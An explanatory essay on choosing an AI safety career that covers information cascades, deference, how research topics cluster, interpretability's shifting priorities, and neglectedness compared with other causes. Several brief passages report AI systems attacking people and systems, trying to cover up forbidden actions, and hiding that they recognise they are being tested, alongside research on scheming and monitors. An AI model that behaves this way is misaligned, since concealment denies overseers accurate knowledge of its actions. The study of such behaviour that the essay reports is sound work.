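The researchers think the former founders talked their classmates out of bad ideas. They had no record of the conversations, so they tested other explanations. If the founders had just made business look frightening, their classmates should have taken fewer courses on starting companies, but those classmates took about as many as anyone else. Founders who had failed weren't clearly more discouraging than those who had succeeded. Students and alumni also told the researchers that people with business plans went to the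 founders for advice.

Someone considering AI safety could benefit from peers like these. A person who has spent a year applying for jobs could tell Alice, MacKinlay's imaginary engineer, whether a 32% chance of success within six months is realistic for her. A researcher whose project failed could tell her which warning signs they ignored.

These peers may be less helpful for judging which work does good. A founder finds out within a few years whether customers will pay, but a safety project can attract users, citations and grants without making anyone safer. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, calls this "hidden failure". It warns that a person can be making things worse while all their friends think that person is successful. It cites Holden Karnofsky, who thinks the chance that his own work helps is barely above 50%, though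 he still considers AI safety a great field to work in.

According to Brinkman's post, experts can often explain why a particular project probably won't work, but they disagree in some areas. Advice from experienced people is therefore likely to be more useful for ruling out bad plans than for picking the best one, which is roughly what Lerner and Malmendier found among founders.

### A herd that is right three times in four

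People who reason perfectly and don't care about fitting in can still all make the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year. In an information cascade, people copy the choices of those before them and set aside what they know themselves.

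Suppose joining a new field is either a good idea for everyone or a bad idea for everyone, and both are equally likely. Each person studies the question privately and reaches a conclusion that is right 70% of the time. They then decide one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Say that joining is in fact a good idea. The first person has only their own conclusion to go on, so they join with a probability of 70%. The second person can work out what the first one concluded. If the second person agrees, they make the same choice, and if they disagree, the two conclusions cancel out and they toss a coin. After two people there are three possibilities:

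- Both join, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 59.5%.
- Both stay out, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 19.5%.
- One joins and the other doesn't, with probability 21%.

If both joined, the third person should join too, whatever their own conclusion. The first two are about three times as likely to both join when joining is a good idea (59.5%) as when it is a bad one (19.5%). If the third person has privately concluded against joining, that counts 7 to 3 the other way, but the odds are still about 1.3 to 1 in favour.

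The fourth person knows that the third would have joined anyway, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice. They face the same evidence as the third person did and also join, as does everyone after them. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. By the tenth person, a herd has almost certainly formed.

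The herd is right in 59.5 / (59.5 + 19.5) = 75% of cases. The table compares this with the accuracy people could reach by voting on their private conclusions before seeing anyone else's.

| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% |
| A herd of any size | 75% |
| A majority of 3 independent people | 78% |
| A majority of 11 independent people | 92% |
| A majority of 21 independent people | 97% |

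In this model, people who follow the herd are right slightly more often than they would be alone. But following hurts the people who come later, because each follower's choice doesn't reveal their own useful evidence. If the third person had acted on their own evidence, the fourth would have known more.

A herd like this is also easy to break up. If someone publishes new evidence against joining that is as reliable as one person's private conclusion, the next person's own view matters again, and a few doubters can then lead everyone else to decide against joining. Almost thirty years later, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the theory in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and again described cascades as fragile and often inaccurate.

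Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in a laboratory in 1997. Participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using and earned money for guessing correctly. Each saw one ball from the urn in private and heard all the earlier guesses. In most of the rounds where the early guesses leaned one way, a cascade formed, with people following the earlier guesses even when their own ball suggested the other urn. However, the participants knew exactly how reliable a ball was, while nobody knows whether their own judgement about AI is right 70% of the time or 55%.

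People in AI safety also explain their choices at length, which the basic model rules out. In a version of the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues considered, later people can see everyone's evidence as well as their choices. A mistaken crowd then corrects itself, because contrary evidence adds up until people change their behaviour. The basic model therefore fits a student better if she knows only that eight friends have applied to MATS than if she has spent an evening asking them why. It also assumes that joining is right for everybody or for nobody, but a career that suits one friend may not suit another.

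### How many judgements are in the room?

Suppose someone has ten friends who all think AI safety matters most. If each friend reached this view independently and such judgements are right 70% of the time, the odds that they are right are almost 5,000 to 1. If they formed a herd like the one above, the odds are only about 3 to 1. That is about as much evidence as 1.3 independent judgements would provide, and a herd of a thousand would provide about the same.

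Most groups of friends are probably somewhere in between. Even people who never copy each other can make the same mistakes, for instance because they took the same introductory course. If the errors of *n* people have a correlation of *r*, their average opinion is as good as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten friends are equivalent to about 1.8 independent opinions, and a hundred friends to about 2.

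A group can also reach agreement by losing the people who disagree. Suppose twenty students come to the first meeting of an AI safety group, and each independently judges whether AI safety is the most important problem, with a 70% chance of being right. If it is, about 14 will be convinced. If it isn't, about 6 will be. Once the others stop coming, a newcomer in the spring will find that everyone agrees in either case, so the agreement is no evidence that AI safety is the most important problem.

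Knowing how many of the original twenty are still there would help, but the organisers may not have kept a list. Even with a list, the newcomer would have to guess how many people left because they disagreed and how many left for unrelated reasons, such as a schedule clash.

### When it makes sense to defer

Deference means adopting a belief because others hold it, without checking the reasons. Everybody has to do it. A person who decided about AI safety without deferring to anyone would need to form their own view of machine learning, international politics, the job market and ethics. A first-year student who tried this would probably make more mistakes than one who asked well-informed people.

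The cascade model also supports deferring to an expert. Suppose the first person to choose is known to be right 80% of the time, while everyone else is right 70% of the time. The odds that the expert is right are 4 to 1, which outweigh the 7 to 3 odds on anyone else's own conclusion, so the second person should copy the expert, and so should everyone after them. The whole group is then right 80% of the time, which is better than a herd without an expert. But everyone is relying on one person's judgement. A group that wants to use what all its members know should ask the newest first and the expert last.

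The right expert depends on the question. A safety researcher may be the best person to ask whether models can hide their aims, and a recruiter will know more about an applicant's chances, but neither has special knowledge of whether AI matters more than malaria. Safety researchers are also a selected group, because people who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to join the field. AI researchers in general, whose median estimate of the risk was 5% in the survey mentioned earlier, are less selected, but they may be reluctant to believe that their own work is dangerous.

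People in effective altruism are often advised to distinguish their independent impressions from their final beliefs. An independent impression is what a person would think if they relied only on evidence and arguments they had assessed themselves, while a final belief also takes account of what other people think. Under this advice, people should usually act on their final belief, but say which of the two they are giving when someone asks for their opinion.

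Suppose Ben studies the arguments and decides there is a 70% chance that AI safety is the best field for people like him and his friends. Ana and Chloe haven't looked into it, so they reasonably adopt his figure. Dan then asks all three and hears 70% each time. If he treats these as three independent judgements, he'll multiply three odds of 7 to 3 together and arrive at 93%. If Ana and Chloe had given their own independent impressions, they would have said 50%, and Dan would have arrived at 70%.

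Nobody can separate the two beliefs completely, because friends influence which arguments a person hears. But the habit lets someone join a field honestly without being personally convinced. Ana could say that she doesn't find the arguments decisive but trusts Ben's judgement enough to try a summer fellowship. Dan would then know that he still needs to ask how Ben reached his view.

### Checking one's own motives

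People can check whether they are following the crowd into AI safety for its approval by imagining that nobody will ever learn what they chose. The work and pay would stay the same, but their friends would think they sold insurance. If the job then seems much less attractive, approval was probably a large part of its appeal.

This test can't detect informational influence, which changes what people privately believe (psychology textbook chapter, *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*). Someone who has absorbed their friends' view of AI would make the same choice on a desert island. They can learn more by trying to explain what convinced them, what the best objection is and what would change their mind. If they were convinced because people they respect hold the view, they should find out how many of those people have examined the question themselves.

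Writing down a view before asking anyone else also helps. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, this reduced errors by about three-quarters. Writing the answer on a pad and wiping it off after each round helped less, so it's probably better to keep the note. But the first answer there was almost always correct, because the lines were easy to compare. A first opinion about a career may well be wrong, and writing it down can make it harder to give up. The note is most useful as a record. If someone's view has changed a lot since they wrote it and they can't name a new fact or argument, they have probably just picked up the opinion of the people around them.

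Another test is for people to imagine they had different friends. Someone who chose AI safety might never have considered it if their housemates had all worked on tuberculosis. That alone isn't a reason to distrust the choice, since everybody hears about their career from somewhere. But they should be able to say why a person with their skills would do more good by leaving the tuberculosis group for AI safety. The Bocconi results suggest that they should also ask someone which kind of work they do unusually well, preferably a teacher or former manager who has no opinion about AI.

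Finally, they can talk to someone who went to the same meetings and chose something else, or who worked in AI safety for a few years and left. Local organisers usually remember a few of these people and could put a newcomer in touch with them.

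## Do safety researchers crowd onto the same topics?

Safety researchers cluster on the same topics to some extent. In the three-conference survey of safety research, four of the 17 topics account for 73% of the papers, and interpretability alone accounts for more than a quarter. These topics aren't necessarily overcrowded. Models of science suggest that researchers who compete for credit will spread out without being told to, but only under certain rules for sharing it.

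### What people work on

The survey assigned each of its 2,328 papers to a single topic.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (making models behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
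| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Nine other topics | 159 | 7% |

The nine smallest topics include AI control (controls on unsafe models), with 9 papers, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it), with 5. Both counts leave out reports and blog posts.

The ranking also depends on how topics are divided. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal with attacks or misuse, and as one topic they would have 783 papers, more than interpretability. Researchers also change topics. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

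Fellowship projects show what the field is choosing to work on earlier than papers do, because mentors propose them months before anyone can publish the results. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* labelled projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp with their research themes. Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research posts mostly without success, sees each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth pursuing.

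Shares from such lists aren't directly comparable with shares of papers, because a project can have several labels. One of the 137 projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list would look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity and stop the model before it acts. SPAR lists it under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, but in the conference survey it would have had only one topic. If a hundred projects had two labels each and forty of them were labelled interpretability, interpretability would account for 40% of projects but only 20% of labels.

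Fellowships also include work on topics that are rare at these conferences. Another SPAR project is about regulating the screening of synthetic DNA orders, while only 3 of the 2,328 conference papers dealt with biological risk.

A topic can have few papers and still suffer from too much agreement. Transformer quotes researchers who compared the study of scheming (models hiding their aims) with the failures of ape language research 50 years ago. They worried that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group who had long argued that very powerful AI could come soon, and who might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The conferences accepted only 34 papers on scheming and deception, so the topic is hardly overcrowded, but it might benefit from more researchers who doubt the conclusion.

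### How interpretability drew a crowd

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Wiblin wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. By a rough count, preprints on the subject increased about nineteenfold between 2020 and 2025.

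Some of that growth may be existing work under a new name. Researchers in natural language processing, who study how computers handle human language, already had methods for examining the insides of language models. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many of them criticised the newcomers for "rediscovering" these methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

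*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical sense requires a claim about what causes a behaviour, while a broader one covers any look inside a model. The word can also refer to the community that formed around it, or to all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why the older researchers came to accept the label: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

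A professor who takes on a student under the new label may therefore add a "mechanistic" paper without changing topic. Nobody seems to know how common this is. *Unboxing the Black Box* says the term has not caught on widely in universities, which suggests that relabelling explains less of the growth than Saphra and Wiegreffe imply.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people flocked to mechanistic interpretability for bad reasons. He attributes the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was certainly enthusiastic; in an April 2025 essay he called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for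 AI" within five to ten years.

It is less clear whether grants drew people to interpretability. In one tally of publicly itemised grants up to mid-2026, only about $1 million went specifically to interpretability, compared with $326 million to fieldbuilding. If funders did steer people towards the subject, they probably did so through fellowships and general support, while companies did so by hiring researchers themselves.

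Another, more innocent explanation is that interpretability is easy to start. A student can download a small model, choose from a long list of ready-made projects and get a result in a few weeks. This makes it a good subject for learning to do research and for applying to a fellowship, whether or not it needs more people.

### The leading teams change course

Google DeepMind's retreat began in March 2025, when its researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's internal activity into simpler features, which researchers then try to name. By the time of his interview with Wiblin, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

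Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team instead works directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well, chooses those it is best placed to solve, and measures progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists this pragmatic work as a separate research agenda. Its tools include probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and steering, which changes that activity to alter behaviour.

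The team retreated only partly, since many of its tools still come from interpretability. But it also urged other researchers, in companies and universities, to take the same approach. If they all did, hardly anyone would be left to test whether Nanda was too pessimistic about the ambitious version of interpretability.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on explaining networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

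One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning will miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a network completely, but they are making good progress in translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

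Lindsey's reasons concern changes in AI systems and in what has worked, so the shift seems to be more than a change of taste. But if Hendrycks is right that Anthropic's enthusiasm drew people in, its new priorities will probably redirect many of them too, including some who haven't examined those reasons.

### What defenders can point to

Defenders of the older approach got their best result shortly before Anthropic's announcement. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

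The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job and how much weak activity is included. Cammarata, who works for the interpretability company Goodfire, treats it as a rough guide. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) found the work interesting but wanted to know which texts it was based on. An explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt does. Therefore, testingthewaters proposed testing the explanations on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn on the spot, and prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

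Anthropic has shown that interpretability can be useful without fully explaining a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the original information. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method did better than those using the comparison methods.

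The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases by other methods. The result also supports the new priorities more than the original plan, because researchers can use the tool without identifying the network's parts.

Together, these results are good evidence that interpretability has produced something. They show less clearly whether it needs another hundred people, since a few well-equipped teams might have produced the same results anyway.

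### Ten researchers and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods. He pointed out that if each backs the method most likely to succeed, they may all choose the same one, even when splitting up would give the community a better chance of success.

Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. Method A has a 60% chance of being sound, and method B has a 40% chance, independent of A. Each researcher using a sound method has a 30% chance of finding the solution, and nobody can find it using an unsound one. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 58.3%.

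The last two columns of the table assume that everyone working on a successful method gets an equal share of one unit of credit.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that somebody succeeds | Expected credit per person on A | Expected credit per person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 0.058 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 62.7% | 0.064 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 2 | 65.4% | 0.071 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 3 | 66.9% | 0.079 | 0.088 |
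| 6 | 4 | 67.2% | 0.088 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 5 | 66.6% | 0.100 | 0.067 |

The tenth person on A adds only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success, but would add 5.1 points on B. The best split is six people on A and four on B, so most should still choose the more popular method, but not all ten.

Kitcher showed that competition for credit can bring the community close to the best split. When everyone is on A, a researcher who moves to B doubles their expected credit, from 0.058 to 0.120. Others follow until seven people are on A and three are on B. At that point nobody gains by moving, and the chance of success is only 0.3 points below the maximum. Researchers who cared only about solving the problem would also spread out if they asked how much they would add to each method, instead of which method was more likely to be sound.

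Michael Strevens developed the point in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists normally credit only whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens argued that this makes sense when repeating a discovery is of little use, because the rule draws more people to the most promising programme than rewarding every success would.

But the rule can draw too many people to one topic. Suppose that in the example only the first team to succeed gets credit, and that the larger team always wins if both succeed. Someone who leaves A to work alone on B now gets credit only if B succeeds and A fails. Their expected credit is 0.051, less than the 0.058 they get by staying, so all ten stay on A.

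AI safety doesn't closely resemble either version. Researchers rarely get credit for solving the whole problem, and each paper on a popular topic earns its own credit, however many other papers there are. A fellow with 10 to 12 weeks to impress a mentor may also find a popular topic safer, because more people can help and more employers will understand the result. So the dilution of credit that moves people to B in Kitcher's model is probably weaker in AI safety.

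### When a field hears bad news too quickly

Even a field whose researchers start out well divided among different ideas can lose that balance. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) discusses research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and for about thirty years most researchers set aside the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

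In Zollman's computer model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, each using the one that looks better on the evidence they have seen. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often than when each scientist saw the results of only a few others. Strong initial opinions could also keep both methods in use long enough for the group to find the better one. But when scientists had strong opinions and communicated poorly, they stuck with the worse method for too long.

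In a simpler case, an established method works 50% of the time and a new one 55%, but nobody knows that yet. In ten trials, the new method has a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If four laboratories wait for a fifth to run those trials, and all five drop the new method after a result that bad, there is a 26% chance that they abandon the better method. If each runs its own ten trials before hearing from the others, the chance that all five get a result that bad is about 0.1%.

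In the 2017 paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general Zollman's result is. They found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of hard problems, where the methods are almost equally good, each test provides little data and the group is small. In the laboratory example, if the first laboratory runs 1,000 trials instead of ten, the chance that the new method succeeds in fewer than half of them falls to about 1 in 1,500, so the others can safely rely on its result.

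Many questions in AI safety fall outside that range. For example, a team can test thousands of times whether a probe detects a lie that researchers have planted, and it should share the result at once. It is much harder to test whether a whole approach will make future systems safer, and only a few teams may be working on that approach. Zollman's warning could apply in such cases. When a leading team announces disappointing results from an approach, other teams would do well to check how much evidence supports the announcement before they also give up.

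If Cammarata is right, many interpretability researchers changed direction partly because of one misunderstood example. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network that seemed to spread the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons. It became a standard example of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Much of the field then stopped studying neurons directly and built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, and knows of no second published circuit like it. The field did have other evidence. In a 2023 study of a small language model, for instance, the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron did.

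### Large fields and old ideas

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

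Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up rely on papers everyone knows, and that a new idea has too little time to attract attention before the next ones arrive. In their data, larger fields have slower turnover, but this doesn't prove that size is the cause. A mature field might also have slow turnover because its main ideas are right.

AI safety is at the small end of their range. Even if including preprints and reports made the true total for 2025 five times Silva's count of 1,282, the total would be below 10,000. If Silva's count kept doubling every year, it would pass 10,000 in 2028, but it probably can't keep growing that fast.

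Machine learning as a whole is already much larger. The three conferences in the topic survey accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. Someone with a new idea about AI control has few direct rivals, but if they want ordinary machine-learning researchers to take it up, they must compete with all of those papers for attention.

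## When is a less popular path the better choice?

Someone choosing between two problems should take the less popular one if the more popular one has attracted more people than its extra importance justifies, or if they would be much better at the less popular work. The calculation is simple, but people disagree widely about the numbers to put into it.

### How many people should each problem have?

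Suppose every doubling of the effort on a problem brings the same benefit. One more worker then adds *w*/*n*, where *n* is the number of people already working on the problem and *w* is its importance times its tractability. Tractability here means the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. 80,000 Hours has measured it this way since 2017, by asking what share of a problem people could solve by doubling the resources.

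Suppose a bigger problem, A, has *N* workers, and *W* is its importance times its tractability. Let *n* and *w* be the same quantities for a smaller problem, B. Moving a worker from B to A does good as long as *W*/*N* is larger than *w*/*n*. Once the two ratios are equal, no further move helps. At that point *N*/*n* = *W*/*w*, so the best division gives each problem workers in proportion to its importance times its tractability. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt conjectured in *Areas of endeavour* that researchers who know how valuable each problem in their field is, but not how hard, should work on all the problems at once, in proportion to their value.

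In the invented example below, A is ten times as important as B and equally tractable. B has 200 workers, and one more worker adds 5 units.

| Workers on A | Added by one more on A | Added by one more on B | Added on B by someone three times better at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 1,100 | 9.1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

With 1,100 workers, A is much less neglected than B, but it is still the better choice for someone equally good at both. If the 1,300 people could switch paths, about 80 of those on B should move to A. A's advantage disappears once it has 2,000 workers, which would take two or three years if it grew as fast as AI safety has.

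Personal fit can reverse the answer. Someone who would be three times as productive on B adds 15 units there and only 9.1 on A. This person should choose A only if it has fewer than about 670 workers. Someone three times as productive on A should choose it until it has 6,000 workers. For people who know their own abilities well, fit may therefore be a better guide than another headcount.

The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose one more worker would do ten times as much good on A as on B if both had the same number of people. If returns follow the square-root pattern found in some young fields, A would remain the better choice until it had 20,000 workers, rather than 2,000. Returns to money may diminish even more slowly. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default,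 but in 2021 it assumed that returns diminish much more slowly for the charities GiveWell recommends. Under that assumption, an option ten times as good as another should get more than 460 times as much money.

A group that is still learning which problems matter should spread out more than the proportional rule suggests. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives rough shares for a community whose members all agree on the priorities:

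- 40% of people on the most pressing problem
- 23% on the next one or two
- 12% on research into which problems matter most
- 15% on neglected areas that might later move to the top
- 10% on areas with a high chance of success

If A and B were the only two problems, the proportional rule would put 91% of people on A. One reason for the flatter spread is that someone who explores a new problem and finds it promising can tell others, who can then follow. 80,000 Hours warns that its shares could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Gavin and Jan, in *We can do better than argmax*, also recommend that a community divide its resources among several options according to its confidence in each, instead of giving everything to the best-looking one.

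### The main alternatives

The table shows roughly what each problem receives now. The nuclear war figure comes from Linsefors and Ace, and the others from several 80,000 Hours pages.

| Problem | People or money |
|---|---|
| AI risks | About 1,000 people on alignment and control, fewer than 10,000 on all AI risks |
| Worst-case pandemics | About $1 billion a year from donors, probably less than $10 billion in total |
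| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly for prevention |
| Farmed animals | About $400 million a year from donors |
| Global health | About $300 billion a year, by an older estimate |
| Moral status of digital minds | A handful of people |

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts engineered pandemics third, "nearly tied" with loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power. Covid most likely killed more than 20 million people, and an engineered virus could be both more infectious and more lethal. The problem is unusually solvable, because many defences work against any virus. Laboratories can sequence waste water to detect an unknown virus while it is still spreading unnoticed, governments can stockpile protective equipment, and ultraviolet lamps can sterilise the air in buildings. Much of this work needs engineers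 and people who can build organisations, so an applicant turned away from AI safety operations jobs might do well here.

It is no longer clear whether AI safety or pandemic prevention is more neglected. By Manifund's count, donors expected to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, nearly twice what 80,000 Hours reports for pandemic prevention. But pandemic prevention gets more government money.

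The case for working on nuclear war is stronger for someone who gives little weight to future generations. 80,000 Hours points out that, for people alive today, a nuclear war that kills everybody is only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people. It is much worse only if one also counts everyone who would have lived later. Many people rank AI above nuclear war because it seems more likely to end humanity, so someone who gives future generations less weight may rank them differently. 80,000 Hours still lists work on nuclear weapons among its top career paths, and great power conflict among its core problems. William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said some years ago that work on great power war could take in far more people than AI or pandemic work, including people with no background in machine learning or biology.

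80,000 Hours estimates that about a trillion animals a year die in factory farms. One campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and it has kept around a billion hens out of cages, at less than nine cents each. Whether farmed animal work beats work on AI depends heavily on how much a hen's suffering counts. But *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* argues that effective altruism spends far less on animals than its typical member's own values would imply.

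Global health is the least neglected problem in the table, but about 10 million people in poorer countries still die every year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage. The best charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. 80,000 Hours calculates that a year at an organisation like the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. Researchers can also count the deaths prevented, whereas an AI safety researcher may never find out whether their work helped.

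Digital minds are at the other extreme. If AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, they may soon outnumber people, and most companies will probably treat them as tools. Giving them full rights might also be dangerous, because they could quickly outvote or outcompete humans. If 20 people work on how to treat digital minds and 1,100 work on AI safety, then AI safety's importance multiplied by its tractability must be 55 times as high for the two to be equally good choices. The main weakness of work on digital minds is its tractability, since nobody has a good theory of how consciousness arises, even in humans.

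### AI may still come first

80,000 Hours replies that AI is so important and urgent that its popularity hardly matters yet. *Our list of the most pressing world problems* says AI "might be the most consequential thing to happen in history" and is advancing too fast for people to "wait to see how things go". It adds that the issue is "still hugely neglected", with many fewer people working on it than on climate change or global health.

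The comparison with climate change is little help to a newcomer, because the strongest alternatives are pandemics and digital minds, which may be as neglected as AI or more so. The result also depends on how broadly workers are counted. In the invented example, B would be five times as good a choice as A if A had 10,000 workers, the upper limit 80,000 Hours gives for all AI risks. A fair comparison using that wider count for AI would count workers on the alternative just as broadly.

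80,000 Hours thinks AI work could plausibly do 100 times as much good as work on the best global health programmes, partly because AI risks get less than 1% as much investment. With logarithmic returns, that gap makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable only if doubling spending would do as much good in either field. Researchers can use trials to estimate what doubling would do for global health, but they have to guess for AI safety.

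The urgency of AI risk is a stronger argument against some alternatives than others. If AI might cause a catastrophe within ten years, a biologist who plans to work on pandemics first and AI later may run out of time. If advanced AI goes well, it could also speed up the search for new treatments and cheap substitutes for meat, which would reduce the value of a thirty-year research programme on either. But advanced AI would not help a child who dies of malaria next year, so distributing bed nets now keeps its value.

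80,000 Hours thinks that AI and pandemics would plausibly remain the top problems even for someone who cares only about people alive today, provided that transformative AI could arrive by 2030. For someone who doesn't make that assumption or count animals or future people, global health might come first. But 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus and says its views on problems unrelated to AI probably won't stay current, so its case against the alternatives is less up to date than its case for AI.

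Its list also already takes neglectedness into account. Only tens of people work on AI-enabled power grabs, and if the ranking is right, that is part of why the problem is near the top. Treating one more person on power grabs as worth twenty times as much, because the top three problems are nearly tied and this one has so few people, would therefore count neglectedness twice.

80,000 Hours thinks that even someone who accepts its whole argument for working on AI safety may have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better, and that new people should spread out when a problem can't absorb them. So someone with a very good offer in pandemic prevention and only a vague hope of a post in AI safety can accept the argument and still take the offer.

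### Why a field may be empty

People may have good reason to avoid a problem. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers donors who all have the same values and good information. They keep moving money to wherever it does the most good, until an extra dollar is worth the same in every problem they fund. Among these problems, a newcomer can't judge the value of adding more money from how much each already receives. The problems the donors leave unfunded are the ones where money would do the least good.

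Real donors and workers are less well informed and less united than that, so neglectedness is usually some evidence in a problem's favour, but weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose two problems look equally important and tractable, but one has 1,000 workers and the other has 100. By the formula, a newcomer would do ten times as much good in the smaller field. If the 1,000 stayed away because the smaller problem is only a fifth as tractable as it looks, the newcomer would do only twice as much good there.

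It helps to find out why few people work on a problem. Farmed animals and people who haven't been born can't vote, pay or complain, so one would expect both to get less help than they should. This explanation has nothing to do with whether help would work. By contrast, a newcomer should worry if three capable teams have tried a problem and given up. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a shallow investigation of a problem provides much better evidence than the general rule that neglected problems are promising.

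An empty field also takes work to set up. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) describes looking into bait fish and rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first counting it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on them. But the first person in such a field has no earlier research to build on and nobody to learn from. They will probably have to start an organisation staffed by beginners and persuade donors to care about an unfamiliar problem. In a discussion that saulius quotes, MacAskill described returns as an S-curve, with each extra unit of effort achieving more than the last at first, and less later on. He thought AI safety had already been through the difficult early stage, which is a reason to keep adding people there instead of starting many new fields at once.

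For someone deciding alone, the value of being first depends on whether others will continue the groundwork. It would make sense to find those people before starting, or at least a funder who would pay them.

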